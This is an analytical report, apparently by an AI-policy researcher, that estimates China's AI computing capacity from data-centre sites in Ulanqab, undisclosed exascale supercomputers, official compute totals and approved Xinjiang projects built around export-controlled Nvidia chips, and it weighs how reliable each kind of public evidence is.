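The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg article based on research by BloombergNEF, describes a plan for eastern cities to handle requests that can't wait, such as those from self-driving cars, while storage and model training move west. Training suits a remote site in principle because no user is waiting for an answer.

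Ulanqab doesn't fit this division well, because it is cheap and sparsely populated but only 350 km from Beijing. Caixin Global reports a network delay of 4 milliseconds between the two. If that is for a round trip, it is close to the physical limit, since light in a glass fibre takes about 3.5 milliseconds to travel 350 km and back. A government action plan from July 2021 set a target of less than 20 milliseconds for new data centres. A person typing a question to a chatbot would not notice either delay.

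A data centre in Ulanqab can therefore do inference for Beijing as well as training. Local officials want both and mention them in their three-year plan from 2025. Xinhua advertises the short delay as good for both training and inference. An industry analyst quoted by Global Times (2026) expects the city's AI clusters to serve demand from the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region.

There is some direct evidence of training in Ulanqab. Alibaba's cloud business and the carmaker XPeng announced a computing centre there called Fuyao, and Interconnected's *Why China's Road to Self-Driving Goes Through Inner Mongolia* describes it as dedicated to training XPeng's self-driving system. The customer, city and purpose are all public. Fuyao fits the plan's logic, because a car has to react at once on the road but the company can train its software hundreds of kilometres away. However, a self-driving system is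 not one of the general-purpose models that people usually mean by frontier AI.

Wang Chaoyang of Alibaba Cloud told Caixin that training is moving west for cheap energy while inference moves east to be near users. He said small clusters used to stay near the coast, but clusters with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips have moved beyond the Hu Huanyong Line, which divides China's crowded east from its sparsely populated west. Wang is in a position to know, because Alibaba Cloud operates nearly half of Ulanqab's data centres, but he also has an interest in promoting the region because the company sells capacity there.

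Tao wrote in November 2025 that many western sites still concentrated on storage and general-purpose computing. Apple has data centres in both Guizhou and Ulanqab, and it built the Guizhou one to store its Chinese users' data as the law requires. Several national banks planned data centres at Horinger. Remote hubs also run models that have already been trained. For example, the city government of Qingyang, in Gansu, uses a DeepSeek model for public services. A large new building in a western hub could be used for any of these purposes, so its location alone is weak evidence that anyone is training a model there.

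### What stands in Ulanqab

Ulanqab has fewer than two million inhabitants and used to be known for potatoes and weekend trips from Beijing. Published counts of its data centres have risen quickly, but some include planned sites and others don't. China Daily reported more than 50 in operation in May 2025. By the end of that year the city had attracted 84 projects, including planned sites. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported 89 data centres operating or planned, with companies committed to about 15 gigawatts of capacity in the area. Announced projects across Inner Mongolia total 25 gigawatts.

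Very little of that capacity was running in the first half of 2026. The city's statistics bureau says that internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in those six months, 85% more than a year earlier. That is an average of about 920 MW, or 6% of the 15 GW. Dividing by Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other overheads leaves about 660 to 770 MW for the servers.

This is probably the most useful public number about Ulanqab, because it comes from electricity use instead of announcements. It also gives a rough upper limit on the city's AI compute. If every server had held Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and drawn its full power, the city would have had about 320,000 to 430,000 H100e, at the rates implied by Epoch AI's entries for Horinger and Ulanqab. The true figure was probably lower, since some of the electricity went to storage and ordinary servers, though more efficient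 Nvidia chips would raise the limit.

The buildings are easy to see. The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape* reports that more than thirty data centres are visible on a drive through the Chahar High-Tech Zone, one of the city's industrial parks. CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* says its reporters drove for miles between multistorey data centres under construction and could see server racks from the road. Xinhua has published a drone photograph of a VNET site.

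The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relaying a visit by CNN, reports that guards at the Bayin industrial park, where VNET has its campus, scan construction workers' faces before letting them onto the sites. It also reports that company names appear on the fronts of the buildings, including Huawei, VNET and the video platform Kuaishou. VNET is a landlord, so the name on a building may not be that of the company using it.

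### VNET Bayin: a campus with a speculative tenant

Land clearing at VNET's campus began in March 2024, the same month the company held a signing ceremony with the city government. Epoch AI counts one building as operational from July 2025, with 38 MW of IT power. Two more buildings brought the total to 171 MW in November, and a fourth raised it to 221 MW in December. The estimate of 123,000 H100 equivalents has not changed since then.

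These start dates are less firm than the ones for Horinger because they all rest on Epoch AI's three-month allowance for installing equipment. Epoch AI counts four operational buildings in an image from March 2026, but it doesn't report turning fans or vapour, as it did for Huawei's site. It doesn't list a fifth building as operational, although that building was getting its final roof in August 2025, and it doesn't explain why. The latest high-resolution image is from May 2026.

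The city's electricity figures provide a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate. If the four buildings had run at their full estimated power in the first half of 2026, they would have used about 30% of all the electricity that reached servers in Ulanqab. That is a large share for one campus in a city with more than 50 data centres, but it is possible if most of the others are older and smaller. The figures are consistent with the estimate, but they make it hard to believe that the campus had much more power.

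Epoch AI usually uses a data centre's owner as one clue to the type of chip inside, so its estimate of compute depends partly on its speculative identification of ByteDance as the owner. If the buildings held Nvidia H20s instead of Ascend 910Cs, the same 221 MW would support about 42,000 H100e.

VNET's statement that the campus handles training-related requests is the best public evidence of its purpose, but the phrase could cover anything from a frontier training run to small adjustments to a finished model. Confirming ByteDance as the user would not show what the campus is used for, because the company needs computing power both to train its own models and to answer questions from the 345 million monthly users of its chatbot, Doubao.

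Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 MW and 388,000 H100e in the third quarter of 2027. The western buildings may be late, because each is taking about two years from land clearing to operation, versus roughly one for the eastern ones. VNET plans three gigawatt-scale clusters totalling 10 gigawatts by 2036, and Bayin is part of that project.

### Envision Galaxy: one campus, many numbers

Envision, a Chinese wind turbine maker, opened the first part of its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab in August 2026. It announced a planned capacity of more than 2 gigawatts and said the facility could support up to a million AI chips (Envision, 2026). Researchers from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis toured the campus a month later. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a first phase of 120 megawatts surrounded by a busy construction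 site. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* adds a figure for the load of the first two phases. Most of the published numbers are compatible once you know what each one measures.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 120 MW | First phase, delivered in August 2026 | Tan and colleagues |
| 240 MW | Expected load of the first two phases | Tom's Hardware |
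| 800 MW | IT capacity of all four phases, planned by the end of 2027 | Tan and colleagues |
| 2 GW | Planned capacity of the campus at full build-out | Envision |
| 3 GW | All of Envision's data-centre plans in Inner Mongolia | Tan and colleagues |
| 5 GW | Envision's worldwide goal for deserts and dry regions by 2030 | Envision |

Planned capacity is easy to mistake for running capacity. Gerke's *China setzt auf grüne KI-Infrastruktur* gives 3 gigawatts as the planned power connection for Galaxy alone. Global Times called the campus China's largest AI computing park when it opened. The part that had opened was 6% of 2 gigawatts, but a reader could easily have concluded that the full 2 gigawatts were running.

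The gap between 800 MW and 2 gigawatts is harder to explain. Cooling and other overheads might raise the total power demand of 800 MW of IT capacity to about 1.1 gigawatts, but not to 2. Envision's figure must include stages beyond the four phases, or the company has since reduced its plans. Even 800 MW is ambitious. If the first two phases need 240 MW, the other two together have to be more than twice as large, and Envision would have to finish them in little over a year.

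The million chips fit the larger plan better than the smaller one. Epoch AI's estimates for Horinger imply about 1,500 watts of IT power per chip, so a million similar chips would need 1.5 gigawatts. The planned 800 MW could power about 530,000 chips, and the first phase about 80,000, or roughly 58,000 H100e. A million is also more than the total number of Ascend 910Cs that Huawei is estimated to have sold by March 2026. Envision was describing how many chips its power system could support, which doesn't show that Envision or a customer has bought them.

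Envision also promises a million petaflops (1,000 EFLOPS) in its announcement, but doesn't specify the number format. The total works out to one petaflop per chip, which is about the speed of an H100 in 16-bit operations, or about half its speed in 8-bit operations.

SemiAnalysis's visit is good evidence that the first phase exists and was delivered in about a year. It also helps anyone trying to measure similar buildings from above. Galaxy has no central chiller plant, and its liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share one water loop, a design that Tan and colleagues say is common in Inner Mongolia. The loop still needs outdoor equipment to remove heat from the water, and an analyst who mistook it for chillers could get the power badly wrong, as Epoch AI did at first with Microsoft's site in Wisconsin.

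The chips and their purpose are less clear. Tan and colleagues reject the common view that Inner Mongolia is full of empty data halls, but Goldman Sachs found in July 2026 that Chinese customers were moving into new data-centre space more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce. A customer may have reserved all 120 MW without having enough chips to use it. Envision advertises the campus's capacity to generate tokens, the pieces of text that a model produces, which suggests inference. An expert quoted by Global Times talked about training on a million chips at once, but neither source was describing work that anyone had observed there.

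### Why the tenants have no names

Tan and colleagues say that Envision is building all four phases to order for "two internet giants". Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026) likewise reports that the first phase has gone to two local technology giants, but neither source names the companies.

Leasing is the main reason tenants are harder to identify than owners. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, point out that China's biggest data-centre tenant doesn't file the annual reports required of American listed companies, and that several of the largest landlords have never been listed. The tenant is ByteDance, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, a Taiwanese article on the same research. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-centre capacity and rents almost all of it. Huawei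 builds almost all of its own capacity, so the ownership of Horinger was never in doubt.

ByteDance would be the best single guess for the tenant of any large rented hall in China, but that guess would be wrong about half the time. SemiAnalysis expects ByteDance to have 5.3 gigawatts in China by the end of 2026, compared with 3.9 for Alibaba, 2.4 for Tencent and 1.1 for Baidu. Alibaba and Baidu rent more than half of their capacity and Tencent rents about half, so ByteDance accounts for somewhere between 45 and 60% of what the four companies rent. Counting smaller tenants makes the guess slightly less likely to be right.

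Local reports make Ulanqab a slightly more likely location. The Standard lists ByteDance among the companies drawn to the city but does not name a campus. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports that ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, was involved in a group of 12 projects signed in the region in August 2026. But if a cloud business rents the hall, its customers may be using the chips, and a lease would not show who they are.

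Public sources sometimes indicate who uses a data centre. Sinocities notes that the data-centre company Chindata earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, so ByteDance is a likely tenant of Chindata's halls. XPeng announced its centre, and a job advertisement pointed to DeepSeek's plans in Ulanqab. SemiAnalysis sells a database that tracks lease signings, so its clients may know more than the public.

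At both VNET Bayin and Galaxy, outsiders can be sure that the buildings exist and where they are, and have a reasonable idea of the power. They can't show which company is using the chips, how many it has installed or whether it has trained a frontier model there.

### How well the hub map predicts

At first sight, the national plan's map closely matches the known and planned locations of data centres. Epoch AI's three named sites are all in the designated hubs, and so is Huawei's campus at Wuhu. BloombergNEF finds that more than half of planned data-centre capacity is in the north and northwest, and expects that area to overtake Beijing, Shanghai and the other established centres by 2028. Large projects now need national approval before construction, which should keep new ones closer to the plan.

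But the hubs cover so much of the country that a site is likely to fall in one anyway. They include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where companies would have built data centres without the plan. Even in remote areas, the government often chose places where work had already begun, so the map partly reflects where companies had already decided to go. China Telecom started building at Horinger in 2011, Guizhou began trying to attract data centres in 2013, and Alibaba opened its Zhangbei facility in 2016.

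The capacity already in use is distributed differently from the new construction. BloombergNEF says that the north and northwest have much less capacity in operation than the established centres, and that they could account for a third of the national total by 2030, leaving two-thirds elsewhere. According to Tao, more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, and the most advanced ones are concentrated in the largest and richest cities. Her assessment is a year old, and Inner Mongolia's capacity has grown enormously since, but that growth adds to the older centres in the east rather than replacing them.

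Some large sites are outside the eight official hubs. Shanxi province is not a hub, though it lies near Beijing and has a climate similar to Inner Mongolia's. Chindata has a very large data centre there, near the city of Datong.

An official figure suggests that the hubs held only a minority of China's AI compute early in 2025, whereas the list of sites that analysts have found suggests the opposite. Global Times puts the total for all eight hubs at 215.5 EFLOPS in the first quarter of that year, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was for AI. The national figure three months later was 788 EFLOPS. If both figures use the 16-bit format, the hubs had 22% of the total. This comparison is uncertain because Global Times doesn't give the format, and officials may have counted only the designated clusters inside each hub.

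The way analysts search may explain much of the difference. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main hubs for sites to compare with Horinger, so they could only find rivals there. Sinocities built its dataset from news reports and company announcements, which are plentiful for projects in the hubs because local governments want to advertise them. Satellite images add to the bias because they readily show a row of huge buildings on former potato fields but not a converted floor in a Shanghai business park.

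The search for China's AI compute appears to have been uneven. Xinhua gives Inner Mongolia's official computing capacity in August 2026 as 363,000 petaflops, equivalent to about 367,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit operations. The two sites Epoch AI lists there have the equivalent of an estimated 204,000 H100s. If both numbers are right, outsiders have mapped more than half of the AI compute in Inner Mongolia, compared with 6 to 7% of what China as a whole controls.

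A fair test would search a random selection of Chinese cities as thoroughly as analysts have searched the hubs. SemiAnalysis's building-by-building list of more than 1,000 facilities comes closer to that than any public map, but it covers data centres of every kind, not only those with AI chips. Until someone compiles a similar list of sites with AI chips, the hub map is a poor guide to where Chinese companies are training their models now, though it is a good guide to where the next very large campus will be built.

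## The supercomputers China stopped reporting: what state secrecy hides

In Ulanqab, secrecy is mostly commercial, because landlords don't name their tenants. The Chinese state also keeps quiet about some of its own computers, and the best-documented examples are its largest scientific supercomputers. The TOP500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, but it includes only machines whose operators choose to run a standard test called Linpack and submit the result.

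China used to take part eagerly in the TOP500 list. Its Sunway TaihuLight system held first place throughout 2016 and 2017, and Tianhe-2 led the list before that. In November 2019 China had 227 of the 500 systems and 31.9% of their combined performance, according to CDRinfo. Chinese scientists were also open about what they planned to build next. TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype* reported that China had launched prototypes for three exascale machines, which can do a billion billion calculations per second (one exaflop). TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* describes the targets one of the planners gave for memory and energy efficiency. But the first finished machines never appeared on the list.

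Accounts differ on when China withdrew from the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan’s reign* says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) says it stopped submitting any systems in 2022. Other reports imply 2019 or 2023.

### Learning about a computer from its users

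Two Chinese exascale machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, ran the Linpack test in March 2021. In April, a contact at a Chinese facility told The Next Platform, a trade publication, about the results off the record. The contact was unhappy that so much engineering work would go unrecognised abroad. The Next Platform took several more months to confirm the story and published it in late October, seven months after the tests.

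In November, David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program gave performance figures at a supercomputing conference. According to FOSSlife's *Fugaku Retains Official #1 Spot on TOP500*, he put OceanLight at 1.05 exaflops on Linpack, out of a theoretical peak of 1.3, and Tianhe-3 at just over 1.3, out of 1.7.

Better evidence came from the scientists who used OceanLight. They entered their work for the Gordon Bell Prize, a major supercomputing award, and their papers had to describe the machine. Slashdot's *How China Built an Exascale Supercomputer Out of Old 14nm Tech* reports that a March 2022 paper by researchers from Alibaba, Tsinghua University and other institutions revealed more of its design. Lockwood's *New Sunway* pieces together the specifications from these and later publications. The reported number of processors ranges from 107,136 to 107,520, a difference of less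 than half a percent. Multiplying by the speed of each processor gives a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflops, around 15% more than Kahaner's figure.

The location is less certain. Lockwood places the machine "(maybe)" in Qingdao, while Data Center Dynamics' *China may already have two exascale supercomputers* puts it at the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi. Both could be right if the Wuxi centre runs a machine in another city. Unlike at Ulanqab, outsiders know some of the machine's users and almost exactly how many processors it has, but are unsure which city it is in.

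The papers confirm that OceanLight exists and does real work, but nobody has officially confirmed its Linpack score. Jack Dongarra, who introduced the test and co-founded the TOP500, said in the South China Morning Post's *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500* that he had received no results from either machine and that their performance "remains a mystery". insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) found no exascale system in China's own ranking, where the top entry is described only as a "supercomputing center host system".

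Kahaner also mentioned a third machine, which was planned to reach two exaflops at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen in 2022. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China’s two secret exascale supercomputers* forecast a delay because US sanctions had hit the planned processor. In June 2026, a system called LineShine at the same centre entered the TOP500 in first place with 2.198 exaflops. LineShine matches the city and rough size Kahaner gave, but it uses different processors and arrived four years after the planned date, so it may be a different project. According to TOP500 (2026), no other big Chinese system had joined it on the list by November.

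### Why China went quiet, and why it came back

Sanctions are the most common explanation. Pilz and colleagues note that Chinese supercomputer announcements often led the United States to put the organisations involved on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. Several national supercomputing centres were added. Ling reports in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that Dongarra speculated in 2023 that having the world's fastest computer might provoke further restrictions.

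The Next Platform could not confirm a single motive. In April 2021, a month after the tests, the United States announced new restrictions on the organisations behind the two machines, but the contact's complaint suggests that the decision to keep quiet came early, perhaps before the tests. Other supercomputing experts thought China didn't want to take first place only to lose it within months to Frontier, an American machine then nearing completion.

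The sanctions explanation fits LineShine fairly well. Its processors, network and operating system are Chinese, so its owners probably had less to lose from publicity. Experts quoted in The Express Tribune (2026) thought the result might be better evidence of China's wish to show self-sufficiency than of its position in AI.

### Fast supercomputers with little AI compute

They had good reason to separate the two, because Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need for accuracy, while AI developers mostly train in 16 or 8 bits. By Lockwood's figures, OceanLight could do about 5.9 exaflops in 16-bit operations. That equals about 6,000 H100s at their 16-bit rating, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. The figure would be about 3,000 H100e if OceanLight's processor is no faster in 8 bits than in 16.

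LineShine draws 42 MW, about the same as the first building at Horinger, which Epoch AI credits with 19,000 H100e. It scored 7.92 exaflops on a separate test that allows lower precision, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). That matches the rated 16-bit speed of about 8,000 H100s, but the comparison somewhat understates LineShine because computers never reach their full rated speed in a test. LineShine probably still has only about half the AI compute of the Horinger building. Its score is modest because it uses ordinary processors without AI accelerators.

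These machines can still run AI work. The 2022 paper that revealed OceanLight's design was about an AI model called BaGuaLu, with 14.5 trillion parameters, running on more than 37 million processor cores, nearly nine-tenths of the machine's total. The demonstration doesn't show that anyone trained a competitive model on OceanLight. But a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 could finish in two months, well under the seven months it took for news of OceanLight to become public.

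### What Chinese law restricts

Several Chinese laws could make research on data centres harder. They affect different kinds of evidence, but foreign satellites can still observe large buildings.

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, prohibits people and organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. It also restricts the export of "important data". A Chinese operator could cite the law when refusing to give American investigators its server records, but the law doesn't stop a company from publishing an ordinary tender.

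The revised anti-espionage law of July 2023 is a greater risk to researchers inside China. It extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents and data related to "national security and interests", without defining those interests. Someone who collects material on data centres for a foreign client can't be sure in advance what is legal. Site visits have continued. SemiAnalysis and American television crews have toured Ulanqab, but they saw sites that companies and officials wanted to show off.

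The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, also requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which don't qualify as state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A cautious official could use this category to withhold a routine planning document. But in September 2026 the local government at Horinger still announced the completion filing for one of Huawei's buildings, and Ulanqab's statistics bureau published the electricity use of its data centres.

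In 2023, the academic database CNKI suspended foreign access to some of its collections, and some foreign users lost access to Chinese corporate databases. These losses make it harder to trace the company behind a data centre or find a technical paper about it, but have little effect on satellite measurements of power.

China's mapping rules are mainly a nuisance. Foreigners need approval to survey in China, and public digital maps use a coordinate system that shifts locations by up to several hundred metres. An analyst who copies a position from a Chinese map may look at the wrong spot on a satellite image, but a campus with rows of cooling units is big enough to find anyway.

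### What companies and officials advertise

Many Chinese organisations want attention, even for the kinds of projects they once kept quiet. Shenzhen publicised LineShine in May 2026, a month before the TOP500 confirmed its speed, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) names the chief designer, Lu Yutong, and has a photograph of her accepting the award in Hamburg.

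AI data centres get similar publicity because local governments want investment and operators want customers. Strider and SCSP used open sources to identify 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres announced before March 2025, of which 106 were operating. They found at least one in every province-level region except Tibet, and recorded addresses, computing capacity, owners and suppliers where they could. They linked 856 organisations to the construction programme, at least 88 of which had documented ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions. So a military connection doesn't always keep a project out of public sources.

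But Strider and SCSP searched only for sites that Chinese sources called intelligent computing or supercomputing centres, so they would have missed a military facility that nobody advertised. We can't infer from their list how many such facilities exist. The list may also omit some public projects, since a researcher at a government-affiliated institute had counted more than 250 centres built or under construction by mid-2024.

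Even an advertisement for a computing centre may give its owner, city and cost but too little about its chips to estimate its AI compute. Pilz and colleagues found that Chinese announcements often omit the type and number of chips, or give a performance figure without the number format. Some report a total for a whole computing zone, or count server racks instead of chips.

A secret state project might leave even less evidence. Analysts could still estimate its power from the cooling equipment, as they did at Horinger, but they might not know the owner or supplier, which would otherwise help them infer which chips were inside, so any estimate of its AI compute would be very rough. A lack of advertising is also weaker evidence against the existence of a military site than a commercial one, because the military has no customers to attract.

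### Has secrecy reduced what analysts find?

Pilz and colleagues tested whether greater secrecy had reduced their coverage of Chinese systems in the dataset behind Epoch AI's older database of AI supercomputers. They added fewer Chinese systems for 2021 and 2022, but the number rose again in 2024. The combined performance of their Chinese systems equaled 14% of a national estimate by the research firm IDC at the end of 2020, 10% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. They conclude that secrecy has had little effect on their coverage.

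That conclusion is fair for the total, but coverage is much worse for the companies most likely to do frontier training. The dataset had identified only about 8,000 of the 310,000 recent Nvidia chips that ByteDance reportedly owned, and none of Tencent's 230,000. It may include more of their chips in systems whose chip type is unknown, but nobody can tell how many.

The results for individual models are just as incomplete. Pilz and colleagues looked for the computers behind the 25 largest known Chinese training runs and found a plausible match for 16. Eight of those matches were unconfirmed, and in four more the computer was known only from reports about the training run itself. The other four runs were matched to computers that outsiders had found independently, and two of those runs were DeepSeek's.

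### The claim of 6,000 times more computing power

In April 2026, China's industry ministry reported 1,882 exaflops of AI computing power. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), which carries a South China Morning Post report, compares this with China's listed performance in the TOP500, which works out at about 0.3 exaflops. According to the report, some experts think a "dark pool" of computing power may explain the difference.

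The report notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the ministry counts simpler calculations. It estimates that the national total would be 120 to 230 exaflops by the TOP500's standard, which lowers the ratio to between 400 and 700.

Most of what remains probably reflects omissions from the TOP500. AI companies have little reason to run a scientific benchmark on their chips. Even xAI's Colossus in the United States, the largest AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of in March 2025, is missing from the June 2026 top ten in TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

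The same comparison for the whole world shows a similarly large gap. Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 corresponds to roughly 20,000 exaflops in 16-bit operations. All 500 systems on the November 2025 list had a combined 15 exaflops. By this method, the world had about 1,300 times as much computing power as the listed systems, and most of it was outside China.

China's ratio was higher still, at least partly because it refused to submit its fastest machines. LineShine's entry alone cut the ratio from 6,000 to about 750, if China's other listings stayed the same. The ratio fell because one operator submitted a test result, not because an analyst discovered a hidden data centre.

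The government itself announced the 2026 total of 1,882 exaflops, and a state think tank had already published a national figure for all computing in 2021, available in English in CSET's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021). If the 2026 total is for 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million H100e for the mainland. The supposedly hidden compute would then be roughly the stock of chips that outsiders already thought China had, though most of it is at sites they haven't identified.

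The ratio also can't show how many of those chips are used for frontier training. A secret cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would matter a great deal to a Chinese developer, but it would be only about 5% of the official total, so adding or removing it would barely change the comparison with the TOP500.

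## Xinjiang and Qinghai: approved projects and smuggled chips

Some Chinese companies have openly planned AI clusters around chips that the United States forbids anyone to sell to them. Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* (July 2025), based on investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, reports that companies in China's western deserts intended to install more than 115,000 of these chips, most of them in a single compound in Xinjiang. The chips were Nvidia H100s and H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so together they would amount to about 115,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI estimates for the VNET campus in Ulanqab.

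Neither Xinjiang nor neighbouring Qinghai is among the eight hubs of the East Data West Computing plan, so an analyst who searched only the hubs would have missed these projects.

### What the companies planned

Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data-centre projects in the last quarter of 2024, according to RCR Wireless. By June 2025, at least seven were under construction or had won tenders for AI computing services. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* puts 70% of the planned capacity, or about 80,500 chips, in a state-owned compound in Yiwu County, eastern Xinjiang. The compound would then have about as much AI compute as Huawei's Horinger campus.

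Nyocor, an energy company from Tianjin, had one of the larger projects outside Yiwu. It planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers. According to The Decoder, Nyocor meant to lease the first batch to Infinigence AI. The actual users would then have been Infinigence's customers.

Companies named banned chips in official paperwork, but local officials had no obvious reason to object. The ban is American, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China.

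These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but they contain no explanation of how anyone would obtain the chips. After approval, a developer may still fail to raise the money, or may buy different hardware. Xinjiang also offered investors a 20% discount on electricity, which gave them a reason to make their projects sound ambitious. Construction is stronger evidence, but it only shows that someone is paying for a building. A company can even win a tender for computing services before it has the servers to provide them.

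### Could anyone have smuggled that many?

People with knowledge of US government investigations told Bloomberg they were unaware of the Xinjiang projects. They confirmed that some restricted chips had reached China, but doubted that any organised network could supply more than 100,000, let alone to one region. Two senior officials from the Biden administration estimated that the whole country had about 25,000 restricted chips. If so, the 39 projects would have needed more than four times as many as China had.

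The officials' figure now looks much too low. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, which Epoch AI estimates held about 80,000 chips. Prosecutors explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, or about 16,000 chips at the same average price. If the charge is true, one network delivered chips equal to two-thirds of the officials' total in two months, shortly before Bloomberg's article appeared.

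The doubt that one region could get so many chips is still reasonable. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought 466,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its assumptions about the mix of chips imply that roughly 280,000 of them were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The desert projects would have needed about two-fifths of those, and would have competed for them with universities, cloud companies and AI developers all over China.

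Nvidia told Bloomberg that data centres built from smuggled or outdated chips were neither efficient nor cost-effective, and that it provided no support or repairs for restricted products. Nvidia has an obvious interest in playing down smuggling, and for years it insisted that there was no black market for its products. But its point about support is fair, and Zakaria also doubts how usable smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them, though he thinks other engineers may be able to. Repairs matter more for large training runs than for renting out single servers, because a few broken servers can hold up a run across thousands of chips.

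### What was running in Yiwu

The best later evidence comes from the local press. In early 2026 Yu, a reporter for Xinjiang Daily, described a computing zone of about 93 hectares in Yiwu County, which is probably the site of Bloomberg's compound. By the end of January, 17 computing companies had moved in. Yu gives capacity in petaflops but not the number format. If the figures are for 16-bit operations, they convert as follows:

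| Stage at Yiwu | Published figure | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Planned, late 2024 | 80,500 H100s and H200s | 80,500 |
| Planned, early 2026 | over 60,000 petaflops | over 60,000 |
| Being networked, January 2026 | 14,500 petaflops | about 14,700 |
| In use, January 2026 | 7,500 petaflops | about 7,600 |

A year after the approvals, the capacity in use was less than a tenth of the original plan. With the machines that engineers were still connecting, the share was a little over a quarter. If the figures are for 8-bit operations, both shares would be half as large.

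According to earlier government statements cited by Bloomberg, Xinjiang had already built a 24,000-petaflop data centre by July 2025 and made it available to other cities such as Chongqing. That is close to the 22,000 petaflops in the last two rows of the table. The two figures may describe the same halls, in which case officials announced the capacity as built at least six months before most of it was in use.

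Progress was similar in Toli County, on the other side of Xinjiang. Companies there had registered plans for 75,000 petaflops and had 12,500 running, or one-sixth.

Yu doesn't mention any type of chip, so the machines in Yiwu could be Nvidia's or Huawei's. The plan may also have changed. Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025) reports that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove the foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would review more advanced projects case by case. The Yiwu compound is the sort of project this guidance was meant for, since it is state-owned and still lacks most of its capacity.

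Two government sources from later in 2026 suggest slow progress. A May article on the official Belt and Road Portal quotes Paruq Yehya describing computing in Hami, the city that administers Yiwu, as "machines 'waiting for' people", because the equipment had arrived but the skilled staff had not. In June, Chongqing's city government still listed a cluster on the scale of ten thousand chips as an aim for the computing base it is developing in Xinjiang, which would be a modest aim if a cluster of 80,000 were already running there.

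Satellite images could narrow this down. 80,500 H100s would need about 100 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's formula, and the cooling equipment for that would probably be visible from above, whichever chips were inside. But none of Epoch AI's three named mainland sites is in Xinjiang or Qinghai. Public evidence indicates that Yiwu has a growing computing centre, which was far smaller than planned as of January 2026, but it doesn't show that any of the restricted chips arrived there.

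### How many restricted chips reached China

Estimates of smuggling have risen with almost every new investigation.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Biden administration officials | Up to mid-2025 | 25,000 chips | none given |
| CNAS | 2024 only | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100e | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
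| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated its estimate from known smuggling cases. Its median would put smuggled chips at about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%.

Epoch AI estimates the same flow from both ends, starting with diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Its researchers listed every allegation they could find in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. They then lowered the figure to account for claims that might be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, arriving at a median of 530,000 H100e.

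Epoch AI's other method starts from resale inside China. Following CNAS, Epoch multiplies the number of dealers, estimated at between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each one sells, perhaps 200 to 12,000 a year, and adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. The median from this method is 700,000 H100e, and a weighted blend of the two methods gives 660,000.

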